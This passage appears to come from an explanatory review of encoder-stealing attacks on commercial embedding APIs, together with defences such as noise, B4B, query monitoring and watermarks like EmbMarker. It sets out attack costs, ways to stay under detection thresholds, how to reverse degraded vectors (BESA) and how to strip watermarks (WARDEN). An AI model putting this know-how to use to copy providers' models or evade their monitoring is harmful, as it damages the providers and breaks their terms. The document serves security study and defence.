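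These scores compare each ranking with human judgments, so they measure how good the copy is at search. They don't measure how often it returns the same passages as its target, which would be the counterpart of agreement.

### Why copying only the query side works so well for Cohere

When the copy encoded only the queries and searched passages that Cohere's model had embedded, it scored 51.9 on BEIR, 0.9 points below the original. Most of that loss comes from one collection, ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument and the task is to find the best counterargument. The copy scored 43.1 there, compared with the original's 54.0. On the other 16 collections, the average loss was about 0.3 points, so the attacker had copied Cohere's query encoder almost completely for ordinary short queries.

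A customer who already has a search index of Cohere's vectors can use such a copy to embed every future query themselves, without paying Cohere further fees or showing it their users' queries.

Tamber and colleagues attribute the good result to avoiding the errors that add up when the copy encodes both queries and passages. But the Cohere copy scored almost as low when it encoded only passages (47.3) as when it encoded both (47.1), so nearly all the loss in quality came from the passages.

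Errors in passage vectors can do more harm than errors in query vectors, and geometry suggests why. Let *q* be the query's vector and *a* and *b* the vectors of two passages. The system ranks *a* above *b* when the gap between their scores, *q*·(*a* − *b*), is positive. If the copy returns *q* + *e* for the query, the gap changes by *e*·(*a* − *b*), which is small when the passages are alike. For passages with a similarity of 0.9, *a* − *b* has length 0.45, so a query error of length 0.3 changes the gap by at most 0.13. If the copy instead makes separate errors of length 0.3 on the two passages, the gap can change by as much as 0.6. In a collection of millions of passages, some irrelevant ones will also have errors that move them towards the query.

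This can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI copy did the opposite, scoring 49.7 when it encoded only passages and 47.4 when it encoded only queries. Part of the reason may be that only about 8% of the training texts were queries, which may have been too few for a copy that started further from its target. Tamber and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

### Smaller budgets and the choice of loss

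The researchers also trained BERT base on random subsets of the data. The prices below are estimates based on the average text length and the reported training times. The first two leave out the vectors held back to choose the best version, which would have added four or five dollars.

| Training pairs | Approximate cost | Cohere copy, TREC-DL | OpenAI copy, TREC-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
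| 400,000 | $18 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | $145–165 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Provider's model | – | 71.1 | 71.7 |

For about $5, an attacker can get a copy that scores 95% as high as Cohere's model on passages like the copy's training data. The copy does somewhat worse on other text. Across six collections, the two TREC-DL tests and four from BEIR, Cohere's model averaged 59.1, a copy trained on 8.7 million pairs averaged 55.4, and a copy trained on 100,000 pairs averaged 52.1. Using 87 times as much data closed a little under half of the gap between the second copy and Cohere's model. More varied text might have closed more of the gap than additional MS MARCO passages did, but the researchers didn't test this.

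Tamber and colleagues compared losses on the same six collections, again with BERT base and 100,000 pairs from Cohere. The cosine loss averaged 52.1. Cont-Steal's contrastive loss averaged 47.1 with a temperature of 0.05 and 21.2 with a temperature of 0.01. Sha and colleagues had not reported the temperature they used, so Tamber and colleagues chose two values common in training search models, and they acknowledge that careful tuning might improve the result.

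The score rose by 26 points between the two temperatures tested, 0.01 and 0.05, so the best value may well be higher than 0.05. At 0.01, a non-matching vector that trails the matching one by 0.1 in similarity has 1/22,000 of its weight in the loss. Bringing a matching pair any closer then barely reduces the loss, which could explain the very low score at that temperature. The experiment was also small, and on image encoders the contrastive loss outperformed squared error only with larger numbers of queries.

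Even so, cosine may suit search better, because a search system compares vectors directly and can't adjust to the way a contrastive loss spreads them out, as a new classifier can. Tamber and colleagues suggest that pushing apart texts with similar meanings may be counterproductive. An attacker with little money would reasonably start with cosine, which has no temperature to tune.

### What the theft gained

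Tamber and colleagues say that an attacker can replicate the retrieval effectiveness of commercial models for under $300. That claim is too strong for unfamiliar text. The paper itself cites Arctic-Embed, an openly available model that started from BERT base and is a better option for someone who just wants a good search model. Arctic-Embed averages 55.1 on the retrieval part of MTEB, another embedding benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's.

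MTEB's average covers different collections from the paper's BEIR average, and the two commercial models score two to three points higher on MTEB's. If the copies gained as much, they would score about 49 or 50. An attacker would then have spent nearly $300 on a BERT large copy that scores more than five points below a free model a third of its size.

*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) names avoiding fees and offering a competing service as the main motives for this kind of attack, and a free model serves both about as well as a copy. But a thief who wants to search a collection embedded with Cohere's model needs a copy of that model, because Arctic-Embed places texts in unrelated positions. An attacker who wants to manipulate search results also needs a copy. They could use it to write passages that rank highly for popular queries, then publish the ones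 most likely to rank highly in the original too. Tamber and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it, and their scores don't show how often such passages would succeed.

The attack is also much simpler than building a good search model from scratch. It requires one public text collection, one GPU and a one-line loss function, and the attacker doesn't need to know which passages answer which queries. If a provider released an encoder far better than any open one, the same method might reproduce part of its advantage. These experiments can't measure how much, because the commercial models were no better than Arctic-Embed.

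BERT's output before the final linear layer works about as well for search as the full output. In the test of the BERT base copy of OpenAI's model, the 768-number vectors averaged 53.8 and the 3,072-number vectors averaged 53.3. An attacker who encodes both queries and passages with the copy therefore gets a small added benefit, storing a quarter as many numbers as an OpenAI customer who keeps the full vectors.

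### Copying two providers at once

A thief can also combine embeddings from different companies. Tamber and colleagues joined Cohere's 1,024-number embedding of each text with OpenAI's 3,072-number embedding to make one vector of 4,096 numbers. Since both parts have length one, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the two models' similarities. On the same six collections, this average ranked texts better than either model alone, scoring 62.6 against 59.1 for Cohere and 60.2 for OpenAI.

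A BERT large copy trained on the joined vectors scored 57.7, against 56.7 for the copy of Cohere's model and 55.0 for the copy of OpenAI's. So an attacker who already has Cohere's vectors gains one point for another $88. The combined copy beat both commercial models on only one of the six collections, and its average was below both, although the paper says it often beats either one. Using the two APIs together gave a bigger improvement than copying them.

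### The guessed backbone

Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. With 100,000 pairs, the Cohere copy did better on TREC-DL than the OpenAI copy did with 400,000. This is probably because Cohere's model and the copies share a backbone, the pretrained network a developer starts from.

Cohere's public tokenizer belongs to the BERT family, which helped reveal its model's backbone. A copy that starts from the same public weights already splits text the same way and computes many of the same features, so training has to reproduce only the changes Cohere made. Tamber and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's model comes from BERT, because it accepts 8,192 tokens and returns much longer vectors.

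Two models are too few to prove this explanation. OpenAI's could be harder to copy because it is larger, or because its vectors contain more detail. On BEIR, the advantage nearly disappeared for the BERT large copies: the copy of Cohere's model lost 5.7 points and the copy of OpenAI's lost 5.8. A better test would copy each commercial model using several backbones. The researchers used only BERT, and suggest that a copy based on a newer language model might match these models more closely with less data.

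They recommend that providers start from a backbone that attackers can't guess or download, and avoid publishing details that reveal it. Going by these results, hiding the backbone would make the attack more expensive but still affordable. An attacker needed 100,000 pairs to reach about 95% of the original's score on TREC-DL for Cohere's model, and somewhere between 400,000 and 8.7 million for OpenAI's. The extra cost is at most about $160.

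### Stealing an encoder without sending a query

Cohere also published its model's vectors for the MS MARCO passages and the BEIR collections. Researchers use these vectors to compare search methods without paying to embed the text again. Tamber and colleagues point out that they are also free training data for a thief. Passages made up more than 90% of the texts in the attack, so someone who downloaded the passage vectors would need to buy vectors for at most the 809,000 queries. That would cost about $6 instead of $68, even if queries were as long as passages.

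The provider's loss of control matters more than the attacker's saving. A provider can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious accounts or alter the vectors it returns, but none of this affects vectors downloaded from a public site. Withdrawing the files doesn't help once people have downloaded them. The attacker could also train on the BEIR vectors, which cover the kinds of text on which the published copies did worst.

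An attacker can also copy an embedding model using leaked vectors. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), the attacker has no access to the target's API, only a small leaked set of texts with their vectors. They add a small network to an open text encoder and train the result to mimic the target. They use the copy only to reconstruct private text from other leaked vectors, so it doesn't need to be good at search. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, reconstructions from OpenAI vectors in one test were still far from the exact text, with an average similarity of 0.48 to the original, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method.

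### Finding out which model a search system uses

An attacker who wants to manipulate a search system may not know which embedding model it uses, and so which one to copy. Raelijohn and colleagues show how to identify the model from the search results alone. The attacker sees which documents a query returns, but not their order, their scores or any vectors.

The attacker needs a list of candidate models that includes the right one, and a copy of the documents. Getting the copy is realistic if the system searches Wikipedia or a public help site. The attacker embeds the documents with every candidate, sends a query to the real system and compares the documents it returns with those each candidate returns. The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents across both. If the system returns documents A, B and C and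 a candidate returns A, B and D, the index is 2/4. Any value below 1 rules the candidate out. The attacker repeats this with new queries until one candidate is left.

The test used 13 open models and 7,400 MS MARCO passages, from which a language model generated 7,433 questions. When the system returned three documents per question, 1,249 of the questions could each rule out every wrong model. With five documents, 4,547 could, since longer lists give models more chances to differ. Meaningless strings worked even better, and each of the 11 that the researchers tried was enough to identify the model. They also tested AnythingLLM, a program in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. The language model generally refused to answer the meaningless strings, but the program still returned the documents it had retrieved, and the attacker needed only those to identify the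 embedding model.

A system can hide weak matches by returning only documents above a minimum similarity. With a minimum of 0.60, the number of generated questions that could each identify the model alone fell from 1,249 to 194, and the meaningless strings stopped working. But the right minimum depends on the model. For LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, a minimum of 0.60 cut the share of relevant documents found in the top 1,000 from 54% to 2%. For e5-large-v2, even a minimum of 0.75 removed almost nothing, so it didn't harm ordinary searches.

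All 13 models were open, so an attacker who identified one could download it instead of stealing it. For OpenAI's or Cohere's models, the attacker would have to pay to embed the documents, but a collection of this size would cost less than ten cents. A system with its own private model is a harder problem because that model would not be on any list of candidates. A real system may also split its documents in a way the attacker doesn't know, so even the right candidate could return different results.

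Knowing which model produced a stored vector also helps an attacker recover the original text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who has a vector, knows which model produced it and can send that model their own texts.

### Current prices and terms

OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page still lists $0.13 per million tokens in late 2026, so the same embeddings would still cost $88. The rate limits on that page would not prevent the attack. The lowest paid tier allows a million tokens a minute, enough to embed the whole training set in about 11 hours if the attacker sends several texts per request. At one text per request, it would take about 31 hours because of the limit of 5,000 requests a minute.

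Cohere's current price is less clear. *All Cohere Embed Plans & Pricing*, from the independent price tracker CostBench, lists $0.10 per million tokens for the v3 models and $0.12 for the newer Embed 4. But CostBench's *Cohere Embed Pricing Change* (2026) reports that the per-token price disappeared from its listing on 23 August 2026, leaving a free trial and monthly plans of up to about $3,300. If customers can now buy embeddings only by the month, a small attack would cost much more than $68, but a large one might cost less per text.

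OpenAI's terms are ambiguous about whether a company may copy an embedding model for its own use. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks" and the use of outputs to develop competing models. They make an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, and give embeddings as an example, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell the models. Training a classifier on purchased vectors is clearly allowed. Training an encoder to reproduce those vectors for private use seems to fall under both the exception and the ban on extraction.

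OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 gives customers ownership of the outputs but bars them from using those outputs to build competing models, except under a "Permitted Exception". The agreement excludes most claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but this protection doesn't cover customers who break the restrictions. The risk of such claims may deter an established company more than the technical difficulty of the attack does, but it matters much less to an anonymous attacker with a prepaid card.

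Tamber and colleagues told both companies about their results more than a month before publishing, and they share the models and code only with researchers who ask. They cite no case of a criminal or competitor copying an encoder through an embedding API. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that such copying doesn't happen, because a copy used privately leaves few traces. The purchase wouldn't stand out either, since a legitimate customer building a search index might well send nine million short texts and pay the same $88.

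## Defences that degrade the returned vectors, from rounding to B4B

An embedding provider can't simply return worse vectors to thieves, because a thief trains on the same vectors that customers pay for. A classifier provider can distort the scores for "mug" and "lamp", and as long as "mug" still scores highest, the customer gets the right answer while the attacker trains on false scores. An embedding has no top answer to preserve, and any of its numbers may matter to a customer's task, which the provider doesn't know.

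The simplest defences alter every vector, in the hope that this will harm thieves more than customers. B4B, a 2023 defence, instead adds more noise to the vectors sent to accounts whose queries look like theft.

### Fewer features, fewer decimals and crafted errors

StolenEncoder adapts three defences from work on classifiers. With top-k, the API keeps the k entries of the vector with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With rounding, it returns fewer decimal places. With feature poisoning, it adds an error to each vector to disrupt the attacker's training. To find that error, the provider trains a practice copy of its own encoder and looks for the change, within a set limit, that most increases the copy's loss. StolenEncoder assumes that the provider knows the attacker's training settings, which gives the provider an unrealistic advantage.

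The table shows accuracy on traffic signs for an encoder pretrained on STL10. The thief sent 5,250 photos. The customer trained and tested a classifier on the altered vectors, while the thief's classifier used the copied encoder's output.

| What the API returns | Customer | Thief's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector, 512 numbers | 74.97% | 74.57% |
| 100 largest entries | 72.85% | 74.87% |
| 50 largest entries | 67.93% | 72.68% |
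| 10 largest entries | 48.67% | 63.44% |
| Largest entry only | 18.59% | 17.58% |
| Two decimals | 74.62% | 75.69% |
| One decimal | 66.25% | 75.10% |
| Crafted error, length up to 3 | 73.59% | 73.70% |
| Crafted error, length up to 10 | 48.28% | 53.41% |

Keeping only ten entries of each vector lowers the customer's performance by 26 points and the stolen copy's by 11. Rounding to one decimal lowers the customer's performance by almost nine points and raises the copy's by half a point. On the other two encoders tested, the same rounding lowered customers' performance by 9.6 and 7.8 points, while one copy gained 0.6 points and the other lost 2.4. The researchers concluded that rounding hardly affects either side, but for customers this is true only with two or more decimals.

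The copy does better because it doesn't have to reproduce the errors the defence introduces. Suppose one entry of the target's vector rises gradually from 0.02 to 0.08 across a series of mug photos. Rounded to one decimal, it jumps from 0 to 0.1 halfway through. The customer's classifier receives only the rounded values, but a copy trained on them tends to learn a gradual rise, and it returns unrounded numbers.

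An attacker with the surrogate photos for the CIFAR10 encoder can reach 71.40% accuracy without using the API. When the API returned only the 30 largest entries of that encoder's vectors, the copy scored 69.49%, so the attacker would have done better without it. But the customer's accuracy was 68.24%, so the customer would have done better without the API too, which makes the defence of little use to the provider.

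Feature poisoning produced the only clearly encouraging result. With an error of length up to 3, customers of the CIFAR10 encoder got 82.43% accuracy, slightly more than with clean vectors. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from 79.43% to 71.12%, about the same as that of the encoder trained without queries. The same setting failed on the other two encoders, where customers lost at least as much accuracy as the attacker. A real provider would also have to guess how the attacker trains.

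### How a thief averages out noise

Cont-Steal added random noise to the vectors of a small CIFAR10 encoder and tested it on STL10. With the most noise, the copy's accuracy fell from 0.729 to 0.410, while the paying customer's fell from 0.734 to 0.098, no better than guessing among ten categories.

To see how a copy can be more accurate than the vectors it learned from, take a thief who trains with squared error. Let *t* be the target's true vector for a photo, *s* the copy's vector and ε random noise that averages zero. The expected loss is

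$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s-(t+\varepsilon)\|^2=\|s-t\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

Training can change only the first term on the right, which is the loss the thief would have had with clean vectors. The noise raises the loss but, given enough photos, doesn't change which copy is best.

Suppose the true value of one entry in the embedding is 0.60 for mugs, and the API adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A customer who embeds one mug photo might receive 1.05 or 0.20, but the average over 400 similar mugs would have a standard error of 0.5/√400, or 0.025. The thief doesn't have to sort the mugs and average them, because the thief's network has to fit all the photos with one set of weights and the noise doesn't depend on what is in the picture. Errors on different mugs therefore push the weights in different directions and largely cancel. The customer's classifier also benefits from this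 while it trains, but the API adds fresh noise to the embedding of every photo the customer classifies later.

This works less well for a thief with few photos, since a large network trained for long enough can memorise the noise in each stored vector. It also works only for errors that average out. Top-k always moves entries towards zero, so more photos don't remove the error, which probably explains why copies perform so much worse when k is small.

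Adding noise to the returned vectors also gives honest customers a reason to copy the encoder. Their best way to get clean embeddings may be to buy several thousand noisy ones and train a network to predict them, the same method a thief uses.

### B4B adds noise as an account covers more ground

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues observed in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (NeurIPS 2023) that photos from a single task, such as reading house numbers, produce vectors in a small region of the embedding space. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder needs vectors from across that space. B4B therefore tracks how much of the space each account has covered and adds more noise to its vectors as that coverage grows.

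B4B measures coverage with locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns vectors to buckets so that similar vectors usually share one. A common method picks several random directions and records whether the vector points with or against each one. Twelve directions give 2¹², or 4,096, possible buckets, which is the number B4B uses. With 256 buckets, ImageNet photos filled every bucket after about 50,000 queries, while no dataset filled more than 40% of the buckets when there were 16,384.

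If *c* is the share of buckets an account has filled, the API adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,c/\beta}-1\right)$$

The provider chooses a penalty α and the coverage β at which it applies, and a small λ keeps the noise low at lower coverage. The main experiments use α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 10⁻⁶, which makes the formula very nearly σ = 10^(7.5c − 6). The noise therefore grows tenfold each time an account fills another 13% of the buckets, from about 0.0002 at 30% coverage to 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%.

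In a small example, vectors have three entries and the signs of the entries determine the bucket, which gives eight buckets. The second-hand shop embeds two mugs as (0.7, 0.6, −0.4) and (0.6, 0.7, −0.4), which share the bucket (+, +, −), and a lamp as (0.8, −0.3, −0.5), which falls in (+, −, −). If the rest of its stock falls in the same two buckets, coverage is 25% and σ is about 0.00007. A thief who sends photos of animals, food, streets and faces might fill six buckets, or 75%. σ would then be 0.42, which is enough noise to change the sign of many entries.

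B4B's other component applies a different random transformation to each account's vectors, such as shuffling the entries or multiplying the vector by a matrix. A customer who trains a classifier on the transformed vectors loses little accuracy, because all of that customer's vectors are transformed the same way. A thief with two accounts receives vectors in two different coordinate systems and has to map one set onto the other before combining them.

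The main test used a public ImageNet encoder whose vectors have 2,048 entries. LAION-5B is a large collection of images from the web.

| Who uses the API | CIFAR10, no defence | CIFAR10, B4B | House numbers, no defence | House numbers, B4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.41% | 90.24% | 75.47% | 74.96% |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet photos | 65.2% | 35.72% | 63.1% | 19.74% |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet photos | 68.1% | 12.01% | 61.5% | 19.96% |
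| Thief, 100,000 LAION images | 64.92% | 40.96% | 59.02% | 34.43% |
| Thief, two accounts, 50,000 each | – | 39.56% | – | 23.41% |
| Thief, six accounts, 16,700 each | – | 26.62% | – | 24.32% |

B4B lowers honest customers' accuracy by half a point or less and makes every copy much worse, a far better trade-off than any earlier defence offered. Constant noise with σ = 10 damaged the 50,000-query copy about as much as B4B did, leaving it at 36.32% on CIFAR10, but it also reduced honest customers' accuracy to 65.11%.

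That comparison is hard to reconcile with another statement in the paper. Dubiński and colleagues report that customers' accuracy drops to random guessing at a σ of roughly 0.5, which is why they chose the penalty of 1. Yet with twenty times as much noise, customers in the comparison still classified 65% of CIFAR10 photos correctly. Perhaps the two experiments scaled the vectors differently. Scale does matter. For a second encoder whose vectors were about a thousand times longer, the researchers had to raise α to 1,000. A provider would have to calibrate the noise on its own vectors, and noise levels from different papers aren't comparable.

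### Small attacks, narrow attacks and broad customers

In B4B's tests, every single-account attack sent at least 50,000 queries, but published attacks have used far fewer. StolenEncoder copied small encoders with 2,500 queries and Clarifai's with 5,000. Even if every photo landed in a different bucket, an account that sent 2,500 photos would fill only 61% of the 4,096 buckets. At the published settings, that gives a σ of at most 0.04. In B4B's comparison, constant noise of 0.1 lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so an attack of this size would get almost clean vectors. It took about 100,000 queries with ImageNet photos to fill 80% of the buckets, so 5,000 photos would probably not trigger a serious penalty either.

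The copy trained on 100,000 queries did worse than the one trained on 50,000 because the later vectors were noisier. A thief who sends 100,000 queries can leave those vectors out of training.

A provider can tighten the settings. With β at 50%, the copy made from 50,000 queries scored only 15.52% on CIFAR10. With β at 30%, accuracy for honest CIFAR10 customers began to fall, from 90.41% to 88.1%, though lowering α to 0.1 restored it to 90.17%. These results support strict settings only for honest customers like those tested, who each had a single task with at most ten categories.

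Many real customers have broader needs. Measured coverage for photos of 118 dog breeds fell between that of CIFAR10 and that of the full ImageNet collection. A company that runs a search engine for stock photos would send much the same mixture as LAION, and B4B would treat it as an attacker. An agency with several small clients might be treated the same way, because coverage adds up if different tasks occupy separate regions, as B4B assumes. Three tasks that each fill 27% of the buckets would then bring one account to 81%.

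Text search makes this problem worse because search companies routinely embed large, mixed collections, so the customers with the largest bills would often have the widest coverage.

A thief may also want only part of the encoder. Someone who wants to classify birds without paying the fees can send only bird images, stay at low coverage and receive clean vectors. B4B isn't designed to prevent this, on the assumption that narrow queries reveal only narrow behaviour. But when Dziedzic and colleagues trained a copy of a CIFAR10 encoder only on house numbers, it kept about nine-tenths of the target's accuracy on animals and vehicles. In B4B's measurements on a CIFAR10 encoder, house numbers count as a low-coverage task of the kind an honest customer would have. Narrow queries may reveal less about a large encoder, because there is more to copy, but the B4B paper reports no test of this.

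### What separate transformations cost

To combine two accounts, a thief sends the same photos through both and fits a mapping between the two sets of vectors. In the B4B tests, the thief used 10,000 shared photos for this. With a fixed total of 100,000 queries, ten accounts would use every query on the shared photos, leaving none for new ones. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that extra accounts make theft impractical.

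This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10,000. The main test used an affine transformation, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. Without noise, a thief can compute the exact mapping between two such transformations of a 2,048-entry vector by sending the same 2,049 suitable photos through both accounts, which would cost under $7 per account at Clarifai's 2022 price. Noise makes the fit less accurate, but a thief who sends few photos through each account receives little noise. The transformations are more effective against a thief who spreads the work over thousands of tiny accounts, because each account would need about 2,000 shared photos before it became useful.

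A transformation that turns each vector into a string of zeros and ones was the hardest to map between accounts. It also reduced customers' accuracy the most, from 75.47% to 68.42% on house numbers.

All the B4B tests use classification. In search, multiplying the vectors by an arbitrary matrix changes their cosine similarities, so the best match for a query may no longer come first. A rotation would preserve the similarities within an account, but if each account had a different rotation, two departments of the same company with separate accounts couldn't search each other's vectors.

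### Restoring altered vectors

BESA, a 2025 attack by Ren and colleagues, partly reverses alterations such as top-k, rounding and noise before the thief trains a copy. It works because each kind of alteration leaves a pattern that a program can learn to recognise and compensate for.

BESA's largest gain was 24.63 points, from 71.24% to 95.87% accuracy for the copy, using the simplest of the three attacks tested on handwritten digits, with rounding and noise applied together. Digits are the easiest task in this literature, so the gains on photos are more informative. For StolenEncoder on CIFAR10, accuracy under each of the three defences alone rose from 62–65% to 76–79%. On ImageNette, a small set of larger photos, it rose from 67–69% to 72–76%. When the provider used a defence that the attacker had not prepared for, CIFAR10 accuracy still rose from 59–62% to 69–72%. Preparation took four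 to nine hours per dataset on two consumer graphics cards, and the attacker can reuse the result against other encoders.

Ren and colleagues don't list the accuracy of copies made from unaltered vectors alongside these results, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy BESA recovers. They also don't report how much the defences reduce accuracy for customers. They base their claim that such defences work well on an earlier test, in which feature poisoning cut a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. In the same test, customers' accuracy fell from 79.69% to 49.49%, a loss few providers could accept.

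BESA means that a defence tested only against ordinary attacks will look stronger than it is, and that keeping the defence secret gives limited protection. An alteration to the vectors is safe from repair only if it destroys information that customers also need.

BESA does not test its attack against B4B. It suggests the attack would still work when a monitoring system returns altered vectors to suspicious accounts, but this is a guess for B4B, because B4B's noise changes as the account grows and is combined with an unknown transformation. BESA recommends that providers limit queries, look for anomalies and strengthen authentication.

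### Watching the queries instead

Dubiński and colleagues mention that a provider measuring coverage could raise prices, add delays or require computing puzzles rather than add noise. Higher prices would at least keep the service usable for honest customers with broad needs.

Monitoring systems also look for other signs of copying. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes methods such as PRADA, which examines the distribution of successive queries. These methods catch attacks that send many structured queries but can miss attackers who imitate ordinary use.

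To detect attempts to extract language models, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, embed a batch of 1,500 incoming queries and test whether their distribution differs from that of past normal queries. The test flagged every batch that came entirely from an attacker and 59% of batches in which attackers sent one query in twenty. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches. An embedding provider could run a similar test with little extra computation, since it already computes a vector for every query.

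False alarms were more common on real, changing traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on chat logs, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks. It gave false alarms in 11.6% of weeks and caught 60% of campaigns that used a dataset of maths questions. Khilar's own best detector gave false alarms in about 2% of weeks and caught all of these campaigns, as well as between half and nearly all of those in which attackers mixed in ordinary queries. But the attackers controlled at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. When they controlled 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

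Khilar also gives a simple limit on how often any such system can catch an attacker. If a group of honest customers sends queries indistinguishable from an attacker's in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, the system can catch the attacker in at most α/π of weeks. For example, suppose a new search company embeds a large mixed collection one week in ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in one week in a hundred. The system will then catch an attacker who sends the same kind of collection at most 10% of the time. Khilar tested chat queries, where a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts set off the alarm every time. The problem is probably worse for embedding APIs, because they are meant for embedding large collections.

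Anthropic says it protects its chat models by running classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in API traffic, strengthening verification for some kinds of account, and making its outputs less useful for training other models (The Hacker News, 2026). Checking accounts one by one is not enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three companies collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, and that when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

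An attacker may need only a few thousand queries from one paid account to steal an encoder. A strict query limit would not help much, since building and testing four ordinary classifiers on Clarifai's encoder took almost 60 times as many queries as copying it.

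## Watermarks and fingerprints meant to prove that an encoder was copied

Since a provider can rarely prevent a customer from copying its encoder, researchers have also looked for ways to prove copying afterwards. They usually assume that the thief sells embeddings from the copy at a lower price. The provider can then send inputs to the thief's service and check the returned vectors for evidence of copying.

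A watermark is a secret pattern that the provider adds to the vectors it sells. A copy trained on those vectors should learn the pattern too. A fingerprint relies on the way an encoder naturally arranges its vectors, so the provider doesn't have to alter them. Dataset inference looks for traces of the provider's private training data in the suspect encoder's behaviour.

| Evidence | What the owner sends to the suspect service | What would be a false accusation |
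|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Inputs that set off the secret pattern, and ordinary inputs for comparison | Finding the pattern in an encoder that never learned from watermarked vectors |
| Fingerprint | Ordinary inputs, which the owner also embeds with its own encoder | Mistaking an independently trained encoder for a copy |
| Dataset inference | Private training data, and similar data the owner didn't train on | Blaming someone who lawfully trained on the same data |

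All of these tests require the owner to have embeddings from the suspect encoder. They are therefore unlikely to detect a thief who copies an encoder only to avoid paying fees and never lets outsiders query the copy.

### EmbMarker: a shift that the copy inherits

*Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a watermark for text embeddings called EmbMarker. The provider picks a secret vector *t* and 20 trigger words, each of which appears in 0.5% to 1% of the texts in a large general collection. More common words would distort too many vectors and make the watermark easier to notice. Rarer words might appear too seldom in a thief's texts for the copy to learn the pattern.

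When a customer sends a text, the API counts how many different trigger words it contains. It then mixes the secret vector into the original embedding *e* in proportion to that count, and scales the result to length one:

$$q=\frac{\min(\text{number of trigger words},\,4)}{4},\qquad e'=\frac{(1-q)\,e+q\,t}{\|(1-q)\,e+q\,t\|}$$

Suppose the original vector for one of the second-hand shop's listings is (0.60, 0.80) and the secret vector is (1, 0). If the listing contains one trigger word, *q* is 0.25 and the mixture is

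$$0.75\times(0.60,\,0.80)+0.25\times(1,\,0)=(0.70,\,0.60)$$

Scaled to length one, this is (0.76, 0.65), so the listing's similarity to the secret vector has risen from 0.60 to 0.76. With two trigger words it would be 0.89. With four, the API returns the secret vector itself, whatever the listing is about. Four trigger words should be very rare in short texts, since a text contains at most 0.2 on average, but will be more common in long documents.

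A copy trained on these vectors also learns to shift its output towards the secret vector whenever a trigger word appears, and the shift grows with the number of trigger words. Peng and colleagues found that the copy's output shifted strongly for texts with four trigger words even when the thief's training data contained no such text.

To test a suspect service, the provider sends it some texts made of four trigger words and others made of four ordinary words. The provider then measures how similar each returned vector is to *t* and compares the two groups' similarity scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups of scores came from the same distribution. Peng and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.005 as evidence of copying.

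The researchers watermarked vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 themselves and trained BERT-based copies on them. They trained control copies on the same vectors without the watermark. In the table, the gap is the average similarity to *t* for trigger texts minus the average for ordinary texts, multiplied by 100.

| Texts the thief sent | Gap, watermarked | p-value | Gap, control | p-value |
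|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 4.07 | < 0.00001 | −0.07 | > 0.34 |
| MIND (news) | 4.64 | < 0.00001 | −0.76 | > 0.08 |
| AG News | 12.85 | < 10⁻⁹ | 0.72 | > 0.03 |
| Enron (email) | 6.17 | < 10⁻⁶ | −0.21 | > 0.03 |

The test identified the watermarked copy every time, and customers' classifiers lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. But the p-values for two of the control copies are known only to be above 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, as in some later work, the test might have flagged them too.

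Such near misses can be expected because trigger words have meanings, so an innocent encoder may place them slightly closer to the secret vector than it places other words. With enough test texts, even a tiny difference produces a very small p-value. A careful provider would therefore also require a large gap, and repeat the test with many secret vectors it had never used to see how often gaps of that size arise by chance.

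A thief can also defeat the basic test by reordering the entries of every vector the copy returns. This preserves the similarities between the copy's vectors but makes the comparison with *t* meaningless. In Peng and colleagues' remedy, the provider uses the embedding of a secret text as *t* and, during the test, asks the suspect service to embed that text. Both sides of the comparison then come from the suspect, so any change that preserves similarities, including a rotation, doesn't affect the result. With reordered entries, this version still produced gaps of 2.5 to 8.6 on the four datasets, with p-values below 0.00001.

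### Several secret vectors instead of one

EmbMarker moves all the vectors it marks towards the same point. A thief who works out that shared direction can remove it from the vectors before training a copy. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a thief can do this without knowing the trigger words, by looking for vectors whose distances from one another differ unusually from those an unrelated encoder gives for the same texts.

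After the removal, the gap fell to between 0.3 and 1.0 on all four datasets, and no p-value was low enough to count as evidence. The copy's accuracy dropped by 0.7 to 2.7 points on three datasets and rose by about one point on Enron. The thief doesn't need to know whether the vectors have a watermark, because applying the removal to clean vectors usually lowers accuracy only slightly.

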